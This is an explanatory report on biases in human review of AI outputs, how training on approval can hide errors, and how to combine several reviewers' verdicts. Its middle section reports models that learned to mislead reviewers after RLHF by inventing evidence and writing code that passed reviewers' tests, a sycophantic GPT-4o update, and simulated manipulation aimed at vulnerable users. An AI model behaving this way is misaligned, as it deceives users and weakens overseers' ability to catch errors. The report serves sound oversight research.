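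The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals 3.73. If one person rated each version, the padded one would get the higher score 64% of the time, with ties split evenly, which is the same rate as in the first row of the illustrative table above. Adding evaluators would therefore make the mistaken preference for padding clearer but would not correct it.

Padding had its largest effect on ratings of whether the review "covers all the required aspects", which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how thorough their comments look may therefore reward padding. The evaluators knew that their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less closely than usual.

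### Length and formatting in model outputs

The largest collections of human verdicts on model outputs come from public rankings called arenas. A user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arenas typically turn these votes into a ranking with the preference formula used in RLHF, but they score each model instead of each answer.

LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the ranking Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for style in August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

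log odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

The votes determine both the weight w and the models' scores. For length, the style difference is the gap in length divided by the combined length, so 520 words against 500 counts as 0.02, and 40 against 20 as 0.33. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the formula attributes some of those wins to length and the model's score falls. The correction also covers headings, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been the default since May 2025.

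Even small individual preferences can change a ranking considerably. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After allowing for other features, a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 52.6% chance in an otherwise even contest. Length had a slightly smaller association, and a more varied vocabulary had a larger one. Yet correcting for all the features together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The arena's live ranking has its own correction for length and formatting, and turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

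Such a large change doesn't show that the corrected ranking is better. A longer answer may be more complete, and a capable model may use headings because they help the reader, in which case the correction removes credit for real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on users' votes. The ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the uncorrected one did, though each difference could be due to chance. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and say that only an experiment with fixed content could distinguish between the two explanations.

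Small experiments have tested whether formatting sways reviewers, but they don't settle the question. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers in which only one answer had headings, bullets and bold text. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. With only 60 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 68%, so they could have a strong preference for formatting or none.

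The preference for length also varies between tasks. Human judges of spoken conversations in *MTalk-Bench* (2025) clearly favoured longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, annotators judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. But in the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen and rejected answers were similar in length, averaging 956 and 940 characters respectively.

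*SocialArena* (2026) found almost no preference for length when people compared role-played conversations. The longer answer won 51% of comparisons. Annotators had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the researchers credit these steps with reducing the bias. The steps may have helped, but the answers were short, which could also explain the result, and there was no comparison group without the criteria.

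Preferences can change even within one arena. In the first stage of voting at *RSI Arena*, users favoured answers with more bold text, but in the second stage the estimated effect of bold text was close to zero. An organisation therefore can't assume that a correction estimated from one group of reviewers will suit another.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of whether confident wording misleads annotators. The researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and the wording skewed their reports of factual errors. The models are long out of date, but the result is about how people judge answers.

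Chatbot Arena voters show a related preference for enthusiasm. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A plain, factual tone lost to every other tone except a mildly negative one. The votes did not control for content, so the cheerful answers may also have been better.

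Readers can miss a correct statement when it is worded softly. When a user's question contains a false claim, models often correct it indirectly or mix the correction with agreement. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers read such answers and rated how accurate the false claim was. Most forms of correction did not reliably persuade them that it was false. A reviewer who knows the subject may approve a letter to a patient because it contains the necessary warning, although the patient may not recognise it as a warning.

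People can also judge the same response to be more confident when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from a person, as Colombatto and Fleming found in an experiment cited in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. None of this research measured how often professional reviewers miss errors in confident text, so the evidence on confidence is thinner than the evidence on length. A hospital worried about confidence would learn more from a test like the invented one above.

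### Agreement with the reader

People also rate a text more highly when it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI response that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a more critical AI. In both experiments, participants rated the supportive responses about 9% higher in quality.

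Unlike the padding experiment, these experiments changed the advice itself, so someone might prefer the supportive response because they found its reasoning better. In the first experiment, however, that response contradicted the judgement of most outside readers, so better advice is an unlikely explanation for its higher rating.

A chatbot that resists wrong answers can be less popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the version told to agree 9%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect,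 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust.

Participants did not rate the most agreeable version higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already often agreed with users. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its bluntness. Participants never saw the questions used to measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show that they preferred wrong answers.

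In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who asks only which AI people prefer would miss this difference and might train a model to flatter.

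Scientists show a similar bias when they judge reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which one review recommended accepting a paper, the other recommended rejecting it, and the same author of the paper had rated both. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had given them similar ratings. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale, more than twice the effect of padding. The study did not assign verdicts at random, so the favourable reviews could have been better, but the other people's ratings make that unlikely.

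Someone who signs off a letter about another person has less at stake than these authors and users did. The risk is probably greatest when a draft repeats the reviewer's own opinion, as when a clinician checks a letter that supports their diagnosis. A colleague who did not make the diagnosis could review those letters.

### What blinding can hide

Blinding, which means hiding an irrelevant feature from the reviewer, works best for facts that aren't in the text itself, such as who wrote it. Prestige bias mainly affects peer review, but labels can affect judgements of model outputs too. In the randomised experiment in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), UK adults considered an article less accurate if it was labelled as written by AI. Earlier experiments had mixed results. An organisation comparing a model's drafts with its staff's should therefore hide the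 source, although someone checking a draft for release may need to know the source to know which kinds of mistake to expect.

Waiting time is a possible source of bias only when model outputs are generated live. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French arena, warns that users may consider a faster answer more reliable, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that corrects for loading time. An organiser can avoid the problem by showing neither answer until both are ready.

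| Feature | Where researchers have found a bias | What an organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Author's fame | Peer review | Hide the name |
| "Written by AI" label | Public readers of online text | Hide the label when comparing sources |
| Waiting time | A suspected bias in live model comparisons | Show both answers together |
| Formatting | Votes on model outputs, cause uncertain | Show both texts in the same plain format |
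| Length | Both settings | Set a length limit before anyone writes |
| Confident or soft wording | Mostly model outputs | Measure the effect, since the wording can't be hidden |
| Agreement with the reader | Both settings | Choose a reviewer with no stake in the answer |

A writer's identity can be hard to hide from a reviewer. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for the most prolific writers. Fluency is harder to hide because the reviewer has to read the prose. Someone could first rewrite every draft in the same flat style, but the rewriting might add or remove errors, and the reviewer would no longer be checking the text that goes out.

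Statistical corrections for reviewer bias work on averages, so they don't solve the problem for a final check on a single output. If an organisation knows that its reviewers add half a point for length, it can subtract that when it compares two models' average scores. It can't correct the approval of a single medical letter this way, because nobody knows whether the reviewer would have caught a wrong dose in a plainer version.

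## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to see

A reviewer's preference for long or confident answers affects one verdict at a time. When a developer trains a model on those verdicts, the model learns to write what the reviewer likes, and some researchers argue that its remaining mistakes become harder for people to notice. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive people.

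### How selection hides errors

A reviewer rejects most obvious mistakes but can't tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer, so they approve both. A developer who keeps only the approved answers therefore removes most of the obvious mistakes but keeps the convincing ones.

As an illustration, suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 40% are plainly wrong. The model writes several answers to each question, and the developer uses the one a reviewer rates highest. Plainly wrong answers always get the lowest rating. The table compares two reviewers. One rates convincing mistakes the same as correct answers, so the developer picks between them at random. The other rates convincing mistakes slightly higher, perhaps because they sound more confident. The last column shows the catch rate if the same reviewer then does the final check.

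| Rating of convincing mistakes | Answers to choose from | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Plainly wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Same as correct answers | 4 | 81% | 16% | 3% | 14% |
| Same as correct answers | 16 | 83% | 17% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Slightly higher | 4 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 7% |
| Slightly higher | 16 | 19% | 81% | about 0% | about 0% |

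With equal ratings, choosing among four answers raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 81%. But the catch rate drops from 80% to 14%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. The final check adds almost nothing because the selection has already removed most of the mistakes that this reviewer can see. One in six approved answers is wrong whether the reviewer checks single answers or the best of sixteen.

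If reviewers rate convincing mistakes even slightly higher than correct answers, picking the top-rated answer from a larger set eventually makes the output worse. For example, if each answer has a 10% chance of being a convincing mistake, a set of sixteen has an 81% chance of containing at least one, and the developer will pick one.

RLHF adjusts the model instead of picking from its answers, but the effect is similar. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β represents how hard the developer optimises. At β = 1, a one-point lead in score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to its rival. At β = 3, it makes it about 20 times as likely. For any fault, they show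 that:

change in the fault's frequency = covariance(fault, e^(β × score)) / average of e^(β × score)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the original model's answers. Training makes the fault more common exactly when faulty answers have a higher average weight, e^(β × score), than answers without the fault. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, a few faulty answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones, so a fault that gentle training reduces may increase again under stronger training.

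In this analysis, training amplifies biases the original model already has, but doesn't create mistakes that the model never makes. Shapira and colleagues focus mainly on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. A developer can only apply such a penalty to a fault that somebody has already recognised.

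### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the argument on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Reviewers in both tasks judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

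The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
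|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved 50% to 62% more of the wrong outputs than before. In the first row, their catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups.

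Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the mistakes had changed. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the reviewers' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the reviewer had written but 27% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test, although it passed 58% of the full set.

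Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Accuracy improved, and reviewers' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the misleading answers arose because the reward did not always match what was true.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. The most serious ones affect the reading task. Neither reward model received the passage during training. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

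The model being trained received little of the passage either. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the code cut them to about 480. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer but is rewarded for persuasive arguments can learn little except how to persuade. When Chandna's team reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

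The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The reward, passing two simple tests, worked as the paper described. These faults cast doubt on the 18.3-point rise, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, and nobody has overturned the result.

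They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They found no sign that the model was gaming its reward. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. Part of the original result may therefore depend on the older model or the prompts, and they didn't test the two separately.

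Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models by design. They argued that real reviewers in a hurry can't check a long article either, and that many training systems shorten their inputs. They had never told the model to deceive anyone or deliberately rewarded it for doing so. This is a fair defence of using a reward model without access to the source, since many people approve summaries without opening the original, but it is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model, which made it nearly impossible to succeed honestly. The published paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the training as standard.

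Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study in their rerun. They regard gaming the reward model as an important precondition for misleading people, so they expect the effect on reviewers to disappear when the gaming does. But in the illustrative table, accuracy rises from 50% to 81% while the catch rate falls sharply, so better accuracy doesn't show that the remaining mistakes are easy to see. Testing that would require showing reviewers the 28% of answers that the corrected model still got wrong, mixed with mistakes from before the training.

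Chandna and colleagues say that the general incentive clearly exists in theory and has already affected products through user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment reveals how strongly it operates when developers train on the judgements of paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version gave responses aimed at pleasing users, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

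OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real problem, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

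Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

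The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had supplied the new reward. A model that had learned to please users would likely do well in it. Something similar happens in the illustrative table, where the reviewer's second check finds almost nothing because the developer has already selected on the first. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

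OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let users opt in to trying models early and giving direct feedback.

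OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the claim that thumbs-up data played a role is the company's own early assessment. The episode also concerns sycophancy, not factual errors. A single flattering reply may please the person who receives it, but people looking at many conversations noticed the pattern within days.

Training on user feedback could also produce faults that are harder to spot. In simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved properly with everyone else. If 2% of real users were vulnerable, a random check of 50 conversations would include none of them 36% of the time. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, so his objection is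 to that experiment, not to the idea behind it.

### How strong the effect is

People prefer agreeable replies less strongly than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human preferences. When two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. They did so only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct.

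Results varied widely between the collections behind these averages. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. The choice of annotators and instructions may therefore matter as much as the decision to train on human approval.

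Strong optimisation can still turn a small preference into a large effect. Under the standard RLHF formula, a 59% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36 points. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, endorsing it adds 0.36 points, and its answers otherwise score the same. Idealised training would raise that rate to 26% at an optimisation strength of β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5.

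The largest test of selection on real people was in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), where 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with chatbots across three experiments. In some conversations, a reward model picked from at least 12 replies the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open-source models, this made the chatbot 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For models that large companies had already trained extensively, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.63 points.

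False claims were probably a by-product of this selection, not the reason it worked. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. But when the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Selection can therefore reduce accuracy even if people don't prefer falsehoods. Because the participants were discussing their opinions and not checking the chatbot's claims, the experiment can't show how many errors a careful reviewer would have missed.

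*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern after ordinary RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the level before training. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. The paper measured how often misleading language occurred, but did not test whether a reviewer looking for it would catch it.

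Sycophancy remains common in newer models. When Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini questions with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time. Their result doesn't show why. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that using AI graders whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, and placing a profile of the user before the question increased it by 7. Removing human approval from training may therefore not remove the problem.

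The incentive is well established. The mathematics is simple, selecting on human reactions lowered accuracy in a large experiment, and OpenAI attributes a failure in GPT-4o, a widely used product, partly to user feedback. How much RLHF reduces reviewers' catch rates is still unknown, because the setup behind the most direct measurement, by Wen and colleagues, is disputed. The GPT-4o failure shows that approval can push a deployed model towards flattery, but it is not evidence that factual errors in deployed models have become harder to catch.

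When its supplier updates the model, an organisation can measure whether mistakes in its own outputs have become harder to spot. It can check outputs from the old and new versions against the source to find wrong answers, then give those answers to reviewers who don't know which version wrote which. If reviewers catch a smaller share of the new version's mistakes, each mistake is more likely to pass review, even if the new version makes fewer of them.

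## Combining several reviewers' judgements

Additional reviewers can catch errors that a single reviewer misses. How much they help depends on the rule for combining the reviewers' verdicts into a decision and on whether the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### How many reviewers

Statisticians call the earlier formula for averaged ICCs the Spearman-Brown formula. Rearranged, it gives the number of reviewers whose average score reaches a target reliability R, where r is the single-reviewer ICC:

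reviewers needed = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

For the usual target of 0.75, the number of reviewers needed simplifies to 3(1 − r) / r. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an early study of the US National Science Foundation that found single-reviewer ICCs between 0.17 and 0.37. Rounding up, a funder needs 6 reviewers at an ICC of 0.37 and 15 at 0.17.

Entering an averaged ICC into the formula by mistake gives far too few reviewers. Jafari and colleagues report both single-reviewer and averaged ICCs for the psychiatrists who judged mental health replies. For boundaries, the ICC is 0.087 for one psychiatrist and 0.223 for the average of three, and the formula correctly converts the first figure into the second. The single-reviewer ICCs range from 0.087 to 0.295, which gives the 32 psychiatrists mentioned earlier for boundaries and 8 for active listening, the factor with the most agreement. Rounding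 the ICCs to 0.09 and 0.30 first would give 31 and 7.

| ICC of one reviewer | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 32 |
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 15 |
| 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 8 |
| 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 |

The last row comes from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), in which four people rated the stage of recognition that chatbots reached as a user's delusions grew. A single rater's scores had an ICC of 0.82, and averaging all four raters' scores raised it to 0.95. By the usual standard, one rater would have been enough. An organisation can therefore save money by having several reviewers score a pilot batch before deciding how many to employ.

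The formula assumes that the extra reviewers resemble the existing ones and that their errors are independent. Even then, averaging can't remove a bias the reviewers share.

### One flag or a majority

Averages suit scores, but most final checks end in a decision to release or stop an output, and a panel needs a rule for making it. Suppose that three reviewers work independently, and that each catches 30% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If any one flag stops an output, a faulty one gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 34% of the time (0.7³). The panel therefore catches 66%. If stopping an output takes two flags, the panel catches only 22%:

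3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The table applies these rules to the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty outputs stopped | Sound outputs stopped | Fault rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% | 15 | about 47 | 3.7% |
| Three reviewers, any flag | 66% | 14% | 33 | about 135 | 2.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority | 22% | 0.7% | 11 | about 7 | 4.0% |
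| Three reviewers, unanimous | 3% | about 0% | 1 | about 0 | 4.9% |

With reviewers like these, a majority vote lets more faults through than a single reviewer, at three times the cost. The any-flag rule catches twice as many faults as one reviewer, but four out of five outputs it stops are sound.

The choice between the two rules depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this example, the any-flag rule is better if letting a fault through does more than about six times as much harm as stopping a sound output. Missing a wrong dose easily meets that condition, but missing a clumsy sentence in an internal memo probably doesn't. An organisation can also make false alarms less harmful by treating a flag as a request for someone to check the source. It would then recheck about 168 outputs and withdraw only those with a real fault.

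Majority voting works much better when each reviewer is good. If each catches 90% of faults, with the same false alarm rate, a majority of three catches 97% and stops only 0.7% of sound outputs. Majority voting also suits training labels, where errors in either direction may do similar harm, as long as annotators are usually right about both faulty and sound items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

People often justify majority voting with a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing it. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

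Adding reviewers to the panel in the example makes it miss more faults, although the theorem might seem to favour a large panel because each reviewer is right about 92% of the time overall. Reviewers correctly judge 95% of sound outputs but only 30% of faulty ones, so as the panel grows, its majority vote becomes more reliable on sound outputs and less reliable on faulty ones. Five reviewers catch 16% of faults and eleven catch 8%. The panel's overall accuracy still rises to about 95%, because nearly all outputs are sound.

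The theorem also requires that one answer be right, so it doesn't apply to disagreements about values, such as whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

Real reviewers rarely miss errors independently. Suppose that half of the errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because nobody opens the original notes, and that each reviewer finds 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, as before, but the any-flag rule now catches 47% of errors where independent reviewers would have caught 66%:

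0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468

Similar reviewers can't catch more than 50% of errors, however many of them there are, whereas ten independent reviewers would have caught 97%. A majority vote catches 32%, more than it did with independent reviewers, because each similar reviewer is more likely than not to notice a visible error. It still catches fewer errors than a rule that counts a flag from any one reviewer.

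Replacing one of the three reviewers would help more than adding a fourth. If the new reviewer reads the original notes and finds 60% of the errors that the others can't see, but none of the visible ones, the panel's catch rate rises from 47% to 72%. The new reviewer's own catch rate is 30%, the same as the others', so comparing individual rates would give no reason to prefer this person.

Planted errors can reveal this kind of overlap. These calculations also assume that reviewers stay just as careful when they know colleagues are checking the same output, so the organisation should test them under the arrangement it plans to use.

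### Means, medians and strict reviewers

The mean of reviewers' scores takes every opinion into account, but one extreme score can shift it. Scores of 6, 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale have a mean of 4.7 and a median of 6. Most funders rank applications by their mean score, so one reviewer can prevent the funding of an application that the others admire. Some funders let each panel member choose one application to fund regardless of the other scores.

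Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested whether disagreement signals risky, high-return work. They studied 227 funded biomedical applications, which typically had ten reviewers each. Applications with better mean scores later received more citations, and those with the best scores received about twice the average for their field. The spread of scores did not predict citations. However, an application that only one reviewer loved would seldom have been funded, so the study includes few of the cases that would best test the idea.

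A median limits the influence of a reviewer who is always strict. In the study of delusions, one rater gave an average recognition score of 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Those three agreed closely with one another (weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95) but less with the fourth (about 0.69). Taking the median of the four scores largely removed the difference.

Medians are risky in a safety check because they can hide a single reviewer's warning. If two of the clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues rate a chatbot's behaviour "best practice" and one rates it "high potential for harm", both the median and the majority verdict are "best practice". The third clinician may have made a mistake, or may be the only one who noticed that the chatbot ignored a suicidal remark. Sending any harm rating for a second look would catch the problem without giving each clinician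 a veto.

An organisation can also correct for strictness directly:

adjusted score = score − reviewer's average + average of all reviewers

This works only if reviewers receive comparable items. If one doctor checks the most complicated letters, that doctor's low average may reflect bad letters, and the correction would wrongly raise their scores. An average from a few items is also mostly luck. If leniency makes up 9% of the variance in scores, as at NeurIPS 2014, and the organiser allocates papers at random, the best estimate of a reviewer's leniency after n papers is the gap between their average and everyone's, multiplied by:

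0.09n / (0.09n + 0.91)

The organiser should correct for only 28% of the gap after 4 papers, and 91% after 100. The correction can also go out of date. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking*, a study of European fellowship applications, found that each scientific panel had its own grading habits, which changed from one funding round to the next.

The correction's benefit depends on the reviewers. It would hardly have helped the Norwegian funders, whose reviewers differed little in leniency. The psychiatrists differed much more, with Rater A averaging 3.82 for boundaries and Rater C 2.13. But Rater C gave nearly every reply the same score, so even after the correction those scores would be of little use for judging which replies were better.

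### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each reviewer's accuracy from the verdicts alone. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority verdict. It then compares each reviewer's verdicts with those answers to estimate a catch rate and a false alarm rate, and uses these rates to calculate how likely each item is to be faulty. These probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

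In the second step, every verdict changes the odds that an item is faulty. For a reviewer with catch rate c and false alarm rate f:

- a flag multiplies the odds by c / f
- an approval multiplies them by (1 − c) / (1 − f)

Suppose that 5% of outputs are faulty, so the odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. Reviewer A catches 90% of faults, reviewers B and C catch 30% each, and all three have a 5% false alarm rate. A flag from A multiplies the odds by 18, while one from B or C multiplies them by 6. An approval from A cuts the odds by about 90%, while one from B or C cuts them by only about 25%.

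| Who flags the output | Majority verdict | Probability that it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Sound | 0.3% |
| B only | Sound | 2% |
| B and C | Faulty | 17% |
| A only | Sound | 34% |
| All three | Faulty | 97% |

An output that only reviewer A flags is twice as likely to be faulty as one that both reviewers B and C flag, although a majority vote would release the first and stop the second. The organisation still has to choose how likely an output must be to be faulty before it investigates. If it sets that threshold at 10%, it will investigate both outputs.

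The method's weakness is that it has to infer accuracy from agreement. It assumes that reviewers err independently given the true answer, so if most of them share a blind spot, it treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. A reviewer who opens the original notes and finds errors that nobody else can see would appear to raise false alarms, and the method would give those flags less weight. On a question of values, it would give less weight to whoever holds the minority view. Among the three psychiatrists, it could treat Rater C's stricter policy as poor judgement.

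Rare faults also make a reviewer's catch rate hard to estimate. If a reviewer has seen 400 outputs and only 20 were faulty, the estimate rests on those 20, and nobody knows for certain which they were. Planted errors help with both problems, because the organiser knows the right answers and can calculate the weights from them. They have to include the kinds of error that most reviewers overlook, or a reviewer who finds those errors will still get too little weight.

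### What an overall score hides

Reviewers can agree about every feature of a text and still give it different overall scores. Suppose two reviewers both rate letter X at 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and letter Y at 2 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. The first weights accuracy at 80% and clarity at 20%, and the second does the opposite. The first therefore gives X 4.4 and Y 2.6 overall, while the second gives X 2.6 and Y 4.4. Both letters average 3.5, which doesn't show that Y is inaccurate, and the reviewers' different weightings look like noise.

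An organisation can avoid this by collecting a separate score for each criterion and setting the weights itself. It can also refuse to let clarity make up for a factual error. But reviewers don't always judge the criteria separately. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) analysed 24,897 proposals to a European research programme. Three experts scored each proposal on four or five criteria, and fixed weights were used to calculate the total.

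| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same reviewer, different criteria | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Different reviewers, same criterion | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Different reviewers, different criteria | 0.22 to 0.34 |

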